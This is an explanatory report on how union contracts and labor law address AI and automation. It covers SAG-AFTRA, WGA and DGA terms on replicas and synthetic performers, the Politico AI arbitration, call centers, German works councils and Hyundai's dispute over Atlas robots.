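| Altering a recorded scene | No new consent if the change fits what was "scripted" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts |

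Residuals are payments that performers receive when a film or program is shown again or moves to another service. An actor now earns residuals for a performance by their independently made replica if a person would earn them for the same performance.

The pay floor probably protects ordinary actors better than the consent rules do. An actor hired for two days may worry that refusing a replica will lose them the job, and the studio can look for someone else who will agree. But no actor can undercut the others by accepting less than the minimum.

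The dubbing rule gives the choice to the actor on screen, not to the voice actors whose work the replica replaces. A film star may welcome a replica that speaks perfect Korean. SAG-AFTRA has some dubbing performers of its own to protect, because its separate Netflix contract has covered them since 2022 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*).

The union also planned for studios selling their replicas. The original producer stays responsible for the actors' protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. New York's printers had a promise that any buyer of the Daily News would take over their job guarantee, but they lost it when the paper went bankrupt. The replica clause at least lets the union examine a buyer's finances beforehand.

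Another clause requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer, but it is weaker than it sounds because the producer doesn't automatically have to disclose the reason.

### The "Tilly tax"

Publicity about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, made synthetic performers a major issue before the 2026 talks. SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose that any production using a synthetic performer pay into a compensation fund the same amount it would have paid a union member for the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly tax".

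Suppose an actor costs $5,000 and a synthetic performer costs $1,000 to make. Without the tax, the production saves $4,000 by using the synthetic performer. The tax would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the actor's. The production could still use one for a role no human could play, or to save on travel and shooting time, but it would no longer save on the performer's pay.

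This levy is harsher than the one New York's printers demanded in 1965, since it would take all of the wage savings instead of half. Like the musicians' levy on television music, it might have moved some work out of the union's reach.

Two people at the studios told TheWrap that the tax was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical. This isn't entirely convincing, because the tax would cost the studios nothing if they didn't plan to use synthetic performers. The studios evidently wanted to keep the option of using them cheaply later.

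### The "significant additional value" test

In place of the tax, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or program. They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule, and show that a digital replica of a real actor wouldn't do as well. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor would have earned.

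The comparison with a replica makes the test stricter. A producer might say a stunt is too dangerous for a person, but a replica of a stunt performer could do it without risk. That performer would have to consent and be paid.

The two sides didn't define "significant additional value", and the obvious dispute is whether saving money counts. The value has to be "to the motion picture", which suggests that a lower wage bill isn't enough, but a producer could argue that cheap synthetic performers made possible a scene the production couldn't otherwise afford.

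Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the vagueness helps actors because a studio can't be sure an arbitrator will rule in its favor. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he told TheWrap. He also expects the process to take about a month, which is inconvenient for a production with a shooting schedule.

The deterrent effect of this uncertainty depends on the damages. In the example, the synthetic performer saves $4,000. If losing an arbitration costs the studio only the actor's $5,000 pay, the studio still comes out ahead on average unless its chance of losing is above 80 percent. If the arbitrator would award $15,000, that threshold falls to about 27 percent. These figures ignore legal fees and delays, which would add to the deterrent. The right to seek damages above the actor's pay is therefore quite valuable, but nobody knows how much arbitrators will award.

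Crabtree-Ireland is probably right that uncertainty will offer protection in the first few productions, but it is a poor long-term protection because each ruling reduces it. If the union loses an early case, other studios will learn which arguments work. Under a tax, every production would have paid a known amount, and the union would not have had to win a case each time.

The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves gaps. It covers only an AI-generated character that looks like a real person and has no human voice. It excludes a generated face with a human voice, though the actor who supplies the voice would normally be paid.

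### Replicas during a strike

Before 2026, producers could keep using a digital replica during a strike if the performer had consented before the strike began. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* assured members that this would not prevent a strong work stoppage. The union still bargained to change the rule, and producers now may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

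This clause directly limits what studios can produce during a strike. It matters little in 2026, but it would matter much more if studios built up a library of replicas of performers who had already consented to new scenes.

The ban on using replicas during a strike has two weaknesses. It doesn't cover synthetic performers, which by 2030 could be more useful than replicas for breaking a strike because using them requires nobody's consent. Also, a union usually strikes after its contract expires, so a studio might try to impose terms that omit the ban once talks reach an impasse. The actors would have a stronger claim if each consent form also prohibited using the replica during a strike.

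Writers have no equivalent clause. Their rule that AI can't write literary material is only as secure as their contract, and a studio that wanted to use AI scripts during a long strike could try to impose new terms in the same way.

### Games, advertising and directing

Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 to June 2025, nearly three times as long as film actors did. A game can take years to make, so a company may be able to postpone voice recording for months without delaying its release. It can also hire performers outside the union, and both options mean a strike takes longer to hurt the company.

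The performers won rules on consent and disclosure for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. The agreement's full text was available by January 2026 (Smizer and Thomas, 2026, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*). A few months later, film actors got broader strike protection through an outright ban, which doesn't require each performer to withdraw consent.

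Advertisers settled in April 2025 without a strike, while game performers were still on strike. Their contract set rules for making and using replicas (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*). Producers must normally give 48 hours' notice before creating or using one (DLA Piper, 2025). With some exceptions, pay and use fees rise by 5, 4 and 3 percent over three years (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). TheWrap also refers to a "Tilly tax" that will discourage the use of synthetic performers in commercials. If advertisers did accept such a charge, the film studios' refusal had more to do with bargaining than with any difficulty in calculating it.

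The Directors Guild of America (DGA) has the firmest limit on AI. In 2023, while the writers were on strike, it agreed without striking to a contract that bars studios from delegating its members' work to generative AI. The 2026 contract renews that ban and gives directors control over any AI-generated footage made for their projects, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. When negotiating a director's employment, studios must also disclose how they plan to use AI.

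Control of AI footage gives directors jurisdiction over new work, much as Pacific longshoremen gained jurisdiction over maintaining automated equipment. The directors' employers will also pay for a program to teach them AI skills. Directors can claim new work of this kind more easily than actors can, because someone still has to choose and supervise AI-generated shots, while an actor has no obvious role in a scene with a synthetic cast.

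### A weak market and a longer contract

All these unions were bargaining while the industry was shrinking. The WGA reports that the contraction has cut writing jobs and left more members relying on credits from past work to keep their health insurance. In the bargaining model, a slump weakens a union because a strike stops less revenue when studios are making fewer shows, and strikers who have been short of work can't hold out as long.

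The writers' main aim was therefore to rescue their health fund. They won a package worth at least $321 million over four years. About $280 million of that is new money from the companies, and the rest comes from the writers' own parental leave fund. In return, writers accepted higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. When the guild last sought more health money, in 2017, it got a projected $66 million over three years.

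The studios pay these contributions as a percentage of writers' earnings, up to a cap on each project. If AI or a further slump cuts jobs, the fund's income will fall too. Coal miners had this problem after 1988, when operators who replaced miners with machines owed less to the health plans.

The raises are smaller than those in the 2023 contracts. Compounded, the writers' standard minimums rise by 10.9 percent over four years, compared with 13.0 percent over three raises in the previous contract. The actors' minimums rise by 12.6 percent, compared with 15.2 percent. Lost leverage can't explain the whole gap, because inflation had been much higher before 2023 and the writers' extra health money makes up for part of their smaller raises.

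The contracts also run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the extra year for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and the union agreed once they had made it worthwhile. The WGA told its members that it accepted four years to get the health contributions. The unions gave up a year of their freedom to strike while AI's abilities were changing every few months, but the contracts' limits on AI also last a year longer. The writers', actors' and directors' contracts all expire between May 1 and June 30, 2030, so a joint strike like the one in 2023 remains possible.

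Writers approved their deal by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.4 percent in favor (WGA, 2026). Actors approved theirs with 91.4 percent in favor, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Roughly one eligible actor in six therefore voted yes. People have little reason to vote when the result seems certain, so the low turnout isn't a sign of anger. But it's also poor evidence that members are ready for another long strike, and Dalton writes that a walkout never seemed likely.

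The actors reached their deal on May 2, almost two months before the old contract expired. Either the studios had offered enough, or neither side wanted to risk a strike in a shrinking industry. We can't tell which from the AI terms alone, because most of them restrict things the studios weren't yet doing much.

### Enforcement so far

The guild's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, lists court briefs, comments to regulators and support for several bills, but no grievance or arbitration over its AI terms. In December 2024 the guild also had to write to the heads of seven entertainment companies to urge them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work, because those companies own most of the scripts.

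Three years without a publicized case could mean that studios are complying, that the two sides settle disputes privately, or that violations are hard to spot. A writer who receives an outline from a producer has no sure way to tell whether AI wrote it.

The actors' new terms took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to expect a ruling on synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA has since extended AI protections to other work. Its members ratified contracts for television animation in October. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) describes the protections in them as enhanced. In November the union reached a tentative deal with Netflix on their separate contract and planned to publish the terms after its board voted.

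### What kind of bargain these contracts are

The AI terms look different from most of the automation deals on the docks and in the composing rooms:

| Term | Type |
|---|---|
| AI can't write literary material or reduce a writer's credit (writers) | Limit on the machine |
| No forced use of AI software (writers) | Limit on the machine |
| Disclosure of AI material or plans (writers, directors) | Information only |
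| Minimum number of writers per season (writers) | Limit, through a crew-size rule |
| Notice of training licenses (all three) | Information only |
| Consent for replicas and dubbing (actors) | Limit on the machine |
| Day rate and residuals for independently made replicas (actors) | Similar to a levy, but paid to the person copied |
| "Significant additional value" test (actors) | Limit on the machine |
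| No replicas during a strike (actors), right to suspend consent (game performers) | Protection of the strike |
| Work must stay with a person (directors) | Limit on the machine |
| Control of AI footage (directors) | Limit, with jurisdiction over new work |
| Paid training in AI skills (directors) | A benefit, but not a buyout |

Most of the terms are limits, which the studios will have more reason to fight once the machine works well.

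The film contracts contain no levy to compensate people who lose work to AI. A replica's fee goes to the actor it copies, who may benefit from the arrangement, while the actor who would otherwise have played the part gets nothing. Petrillo's record levy instead compensated musicians who lost work to recordings, rather than the musicians who made them.

They contain no job guarantee either. Most writers and actors move from project to project, so they have no permanent job to guarantee. That needn't rule out a guaranteed income, since longshoremen had one even though they were hired by the day. Their employers could afford it because a closed register kept the number of claimants close to the amount of work. Hollywood's unions have far more members than there are jobs at any one time, so they would first have to agree on who qualified.

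The studios haven't yet bought out any of the unions' work rules, because they have little reason to pay to remove a rule that doesn't cost them much. If AI becomes good enough to let two people write a season that now requires five, the minimum size of the writers' room would be the first rule worth buying out.

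## Journalists, call-center staff and office workers: AI terms in other contracts

Unions of journalists, call-center staff and office workers usually start with less leverage than Hollywood's. A studio can't easily replace the star of a series halfway through a season, but a news site can publish for a few days without most of its reporters, and a bank can send its customers' calls to another country. Much of what these unions have won is a right to be told about AI and discuss it before the employer uses it.

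### What newsroom contracts leave to the publisher

The NewsGuild, the largest American union of journalists, is part of the Communications Workers. By August 2026, about 85 to 90 NewsGuild contracts had AI terms, according to the workplace magazine Allwork.Space. In October, staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer overwhelmingly approved a three-year contract with new limits on AI, as Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails* reports.

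Without a specific clause on AI, the publisher keeps most of the control. *In the Matter of the Arbitration* (Espinosa, 2026), a decision on a dismissal unrelated to AI, quotes the Washington Post's contract, which lets the Post decide "the manner and means of operation and production" and "the size of the workforce" unless another provision limits it. Under the strict test that the NLRB restored in 2024, the words about production are probably too general to waive the union's right to bargain over AI. The union would have a harder time challenging the words about the size of the workforce. The contract expires on December 31, 2026, which gives the union a chance to ask for more.

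Public opinion may help journalists. *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an interview in which the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, urged publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing". If readers avoid AI-written news, a newspaper that fills its pages with it during a strike will lose some readers. But readers have to notice that the articles are AI-written, which will get harder as the writing improves.

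### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists formed a union in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

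The union objected to two products. Live Summaries put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage without an editor checking it first. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' articles, for subscribers to Politico's professional service. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and that Politico quietly removed errors instead of correcting them in the usual way.

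The union filed its first grievances in August 2024. On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken the contract because the company had not given notice, bargained or provided human oversight. The arbitrator found factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports, and concluded that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

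After the ruling, the two sides still had to negotiate a remedy. By May 2026, Politico had agreed to close Report-Builder and never bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These details come mostly from the union, but Politico would hardly have closed both products if it had won.

The arbitrator's "yet" leaves room for better models. A more accurate model would resolve the complaint about errors, but Politico would still have to give the union notice and bargain. If it did both and the talks failed, it could probably launch the product anyway. The requirement for human oversight may therefore be the most valuable part of the clause, because someone has to do that work for as long as the product runs.

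The clause doesn't set the number of journalists. The union put its size at more than 270 in December 2025 and at more than 225 when it announced the shutdown, without explaining the difference. A rule about introducing AI won't stop a publisher from cutting staff in response to weak advertising.

### Clauses that keep work with members

In September 2026 an arbitrator ruled that Oxford University Press broke its NewsGuild contract by laying off 13 union members in 2024, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*. The union says the ruling supports wording in many NewsGuild contracts that limits offshoring and the use of staff outside the bargaining unit. The arbitrator was to impose a remedy by November if the two sides could not agree on one.

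This limits displacement, since the employer broke the contract by removing the workers, not just by failing to warn them. But a publisher could argue that software is neither an offshore worker nor outside staff. A union that wants the same protection against AI should name software in the clause, much as Hollywood's directors did when they required that their work stay with a person.

Technology staff at the University of California have a weaker limit. *University of California IT employees form biggest tech worker union* reports that they won a right to bargain over new AI tools. Laid-off workers also get first claim on vacant posts. An organizer wrote in Tech Policy Press that "Zuckerberg-style mass firings won't fly" at the university. That seems too confident, because a claim on vacancies helps workers little if the university has stopped hiring.

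At ZeniMax, a group of game studios that Microsoft owns, the Communications Workers won an agreement that requires Microsoft to notify the union and bargain before it introduces certain AI systems. The agreement also describes AI as a tool to support workers rather than replace them. But Microsoft doesn't need the union's approval, so the workers' protection depends on what they could do if the talks failed.

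### Which technology clauses are common

Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, has collected technology clauses from more than 500 union contracts, according to the newsletter Technically. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge 2020) sorts such clauses by how much say they give workers, from a right to block a technology, through joint decisions and consultation, to advance warning. Other clauses protect workers from displacement after the employer has made its decision.

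The collection isn't a random sample, so we can't tell from it what share of all contracts has each kind of clause. Still, requirements for notice and bargaining recur in recent AI agreements, including those at Politico, ZeniMax and the University of California. Job guarantees like the New York printers' and levies like the longshoremen's are much harder to find. Employers have reason to prefer notice, which slows them down somewhat but leaves them free to cut jobs.

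Equitable Growth (2026) lists public employees, nurses and professional athletes among the workers whose unions negotiate over new workplace technology. Nurses and athletes are unusually hard to replace during a strike, so they may have won these terms through existing leverage.

Kresge told Technically that newer agreements more often set rules for particular tools instead of "technology" in general. Specific wording is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date before the contract expires. A clause about chatbots, for example, might not cover an agent that updates customer records without talking to anyone. Politico's clause avoids this problem by covering any AI tool that materially affects job duties.

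### Call centers

A call-center supervisor can listen to only a small sample of calls, but software can score every one. Companies can also use the same recordings to train AI to answer customers. A union that bargains only over discipline based on the scores may overlook this training, which is the more important use of the recordings.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced a tool that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else. The best agents gained little, and their advantage over the others shrank. At the new pace, the same number of problems would have taken about 13 percent fewer hours of work.

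That tool needed an agent on every call, while newer systems can handle many calls without one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected a 5 percent decline by 2034, or about 140,000 jobs. But it expected more than 300,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Employers could therefore make the ten-year cut in under six months by not filling openings, without laying anyone off.

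When turnover is high, a job guarantee costs the employer little and is of little use to the union, because most of the workers it covers soon leave. AT&T had the same advantage with its operators. A call-center union that wants to maintain its membership has to protect positions rather than just the people who currently hold them, for example through minimum staffing levels or a customer's right to speak to a person.

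The Communications Workers have turned to Congress for the second of these. They support the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill two senators introduced in 2025. It would make companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request. If many customers asked for a transfer, companies would need staff even for questions their software could answer.

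Call-center workers may also do better when they bargain alongside people who are harder to replace. In 2024 about 17,000 AT&T workers in the Southeast, including technicians and customer-service staff, struck for 30 days and won raises of about 19 percent over five years. AI was not the main issue, and the result doesn't show what the call-center staff could have won alone.

### How a German works council can hold up an AI system

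German works councils can't call strikes. Their power over AI comes from the Works Constitution Act, which gives them different rights over different parts of an employer's plan.

The employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes and discuss the effects on employees. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Under these rules alone, the employer can still go ahead if the council objects.

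The council has a much stronger right if the system can monitor employees' behavior or performance, because the employer then needs the council's agreement to use it. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of monitoring people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The rule therefore covers much office software, which records who did what and when. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision, a court can order it to stop using the system.

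Since the board can approve the system, the council doesn't have a true veto. But the process can take months, and an employer in a hurry may avoid the delay by accepting staff training, a promise about jobs or limits on data.

A case in Hamburg shows a limit of this right. An employer let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their private accounts, and the works council asked a court to stop this. In January 2024 the court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts. An AI system that replaces people without recording anything about them could therefore fall outside the council's strongest right.

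If the employer plans large layoffs, the council can demand negotiations over whether and how they happen, but it can't prevent them. It can usually obtain a "social plan", which compensates workers for their losses, and the conciliation board can impose one. German law therefore gives workers more control over monitoring software than over software that replaces them.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

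Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea has about 40,000 members and can stop the company's domestic assembly lines. Few unions are better placed to test whether workers can win a veto over AI.

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026, Hyundai's union declared that it would not accept a single Atlas without an agreement (김, 2026, *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…"노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼"*). Its demands that summer included a veto over robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*) and "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). Lee describes the latter as a new core issue in talks that had usually been about pay.

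More than 86 percent of members voted to authorize a strike. Stan's figure of 92 percent is probably the share of those who voted. The union began partial strikes in July and held its first full-day strike in ten years in August. Each member was out for 60 hours in total. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. Hyundai may recover some of those sales by making up the production later.

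The table compares the union's demands with the company's early-August offer, as reported in *Hyundai strike* (Williams, 2026), and with the final deal.

| | Union's demand | Early August offer | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | +149,600 won | +89,000 won | +100,000 won |
| Performance pay | 30% of last year's net profit | 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won | 400% plus 12.7 million won |
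| Company shares | – | 15 | 15 |
| Robots | Veto and guaranteed employment | – | Shared information and a joint response |
| New production workers | – | – | 500 by the end of 2028 |

The union estimated that the package was worth about 40 million won ($29,000) per member. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that 61.55 percent of voters, or about 48 percent of all members, approved it. The company also dropped ten damages and asset-seizure cases against the union.

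The union got little on robots. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* that Hyundai will "transparently share" its progress on new technology and work with employees on the changes. According to the company, the union also agreed that robots and AI are essential to Hyundai's survival. The reported terms include no veto or job guarantee.

Nothing in the deal's terms slows automation, so they hardly support the reading that *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) presents, of a trade between the pace of automation and job security. The 500 hires, spread over two years, equal 1.3 percent of the membership. If more than about 0.6 percent of members leave each year, the hires won't replace them all, and a workforce that retires at 60 almost certainly loses more than that.

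A study that the two sides agreed on in July could matter more. It will consider replacing hourly pay with a full monthly salary, according to 황 (2026), in *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토*. If robots reduce working hours, a fixed salary would protect members' income much as the longshoremen's guarantee did, but only for those who still have jobs.

The strikes cut Hyundai's output by tens of thousands of cars, so weak strike power can't explain this result. One likely reason is that Hyundai plans to use Atlas robots first at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, from 2028, and a strike in Korea can't keep them out of an American factory. Members could also win higher pay immediately, while the threat to their own jobs was years away.

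The union bargains over pay every year, so it can raise the issue of robots again in 2027, before Atlas reaches even the American plant. Its strike threat will be strongest before robots can keep the Korean lines running. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that the union at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, settled without a strike for the same 100,000 won in base pay and a joint promise to work toward job security. Hyundai's strikers did not do clearly better than Kia's union on robots and jobs.

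### What it costs to break each kind of promise

A right to notice, consultation, consent or veto is worth only as much as the employer loses by ignoring it. The table includes the WARN Act, a federal law that requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give notice of a mass layoff, whether or not the workers have a union.

| Right | What the employer must do | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
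| Notice (WARN Act) | Warn workers 60 days before a mass layoff | Up to 60 days' pay and benefits for each worker |
| Consultation (Hyundai) | Share its plans and discuss them | No penalty among the reported terms |
| Notice and bargaining (Politico) | Give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith | Closure of both products, after more than a year |
| Individual consent (film actors' replicas) | Get the performer's permission and pay for the use | Damages through arbitration |
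| Joint decision (German works council) | Reach agreement or persuade a conciliation board | A court order to stop using the system |
| Ban that only the union can lift (Atlantic docks) | Keep fully automated equipment out | $10,000 a day, and possibly a work stoppage |

Politico could have obeyed its clause by giving 60 days' notice, bargaining, and having people check what the tools wrote. Fifteen months passed between the first grievances and the ruling, and Report-Builder was still available when the two sides settled. If closing a product is the only penalty, an employer may gain by launching first and arguing later. At the longshoremen's penalty rate of $10,000 a day, those 15 months would have cost Politico about $4.5 million. A fixed daily penalty would probably protect a newsroom better than a longer notice period.

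Delay weakens legal rights as well. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette cut its journalists' pay and changed other conditions without their union's agreement in 2020. It ran out of appeals in October 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Editor & Publisher's *Post-Gazette union-busters hit dead end at Supreme Court*. The paper owes its workers millions of dollars, but they had to wait six years, and an AI system could go through many versions in that time.

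### Workers without a union

Nine in ten American employees don't belong to a union, and most of them have no contract that limits AI. They depend on general laws, which mostly give workers information or money and rarely let them stop an AI system.

California's privacy law, for example, lets employees of many larger companies ask what personal data their employer holds about them. *Resources on tech and work for unions and other advocates* links to a toolkit for using this right. A worker could learn that the company records every keystroke, but would need another way to stop the recording. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers use automated systems to discipline or fire people.

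Unlike a contract, a law covers people who could never organize, and it doesn't expire every few years. It also keeps a careful employer from losing business to a rival that automates without any rules, which is how non-union mines undercut the miners' levy. But workers have to rely on an agency or a court to enforce a law, whereas a union can file a grievance itself under a contract. A legislature can also repeal a law without offering workers anything in return.

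Most private-sector workers can lawfully strike without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven men fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. They had no union and had made no formal demand. The same protection could cover office workers who walk out together over AI monitoring, although their employer could permanently replace them unless an unfair labor practice was involved.

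Organizing such a walkout may be getting harder. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how digital technology helps employers fight unionization. Software that tracks work can also reveal which employees are talking to one another, so workers may need limits on monitoring before they can organize to bargain over anything else.
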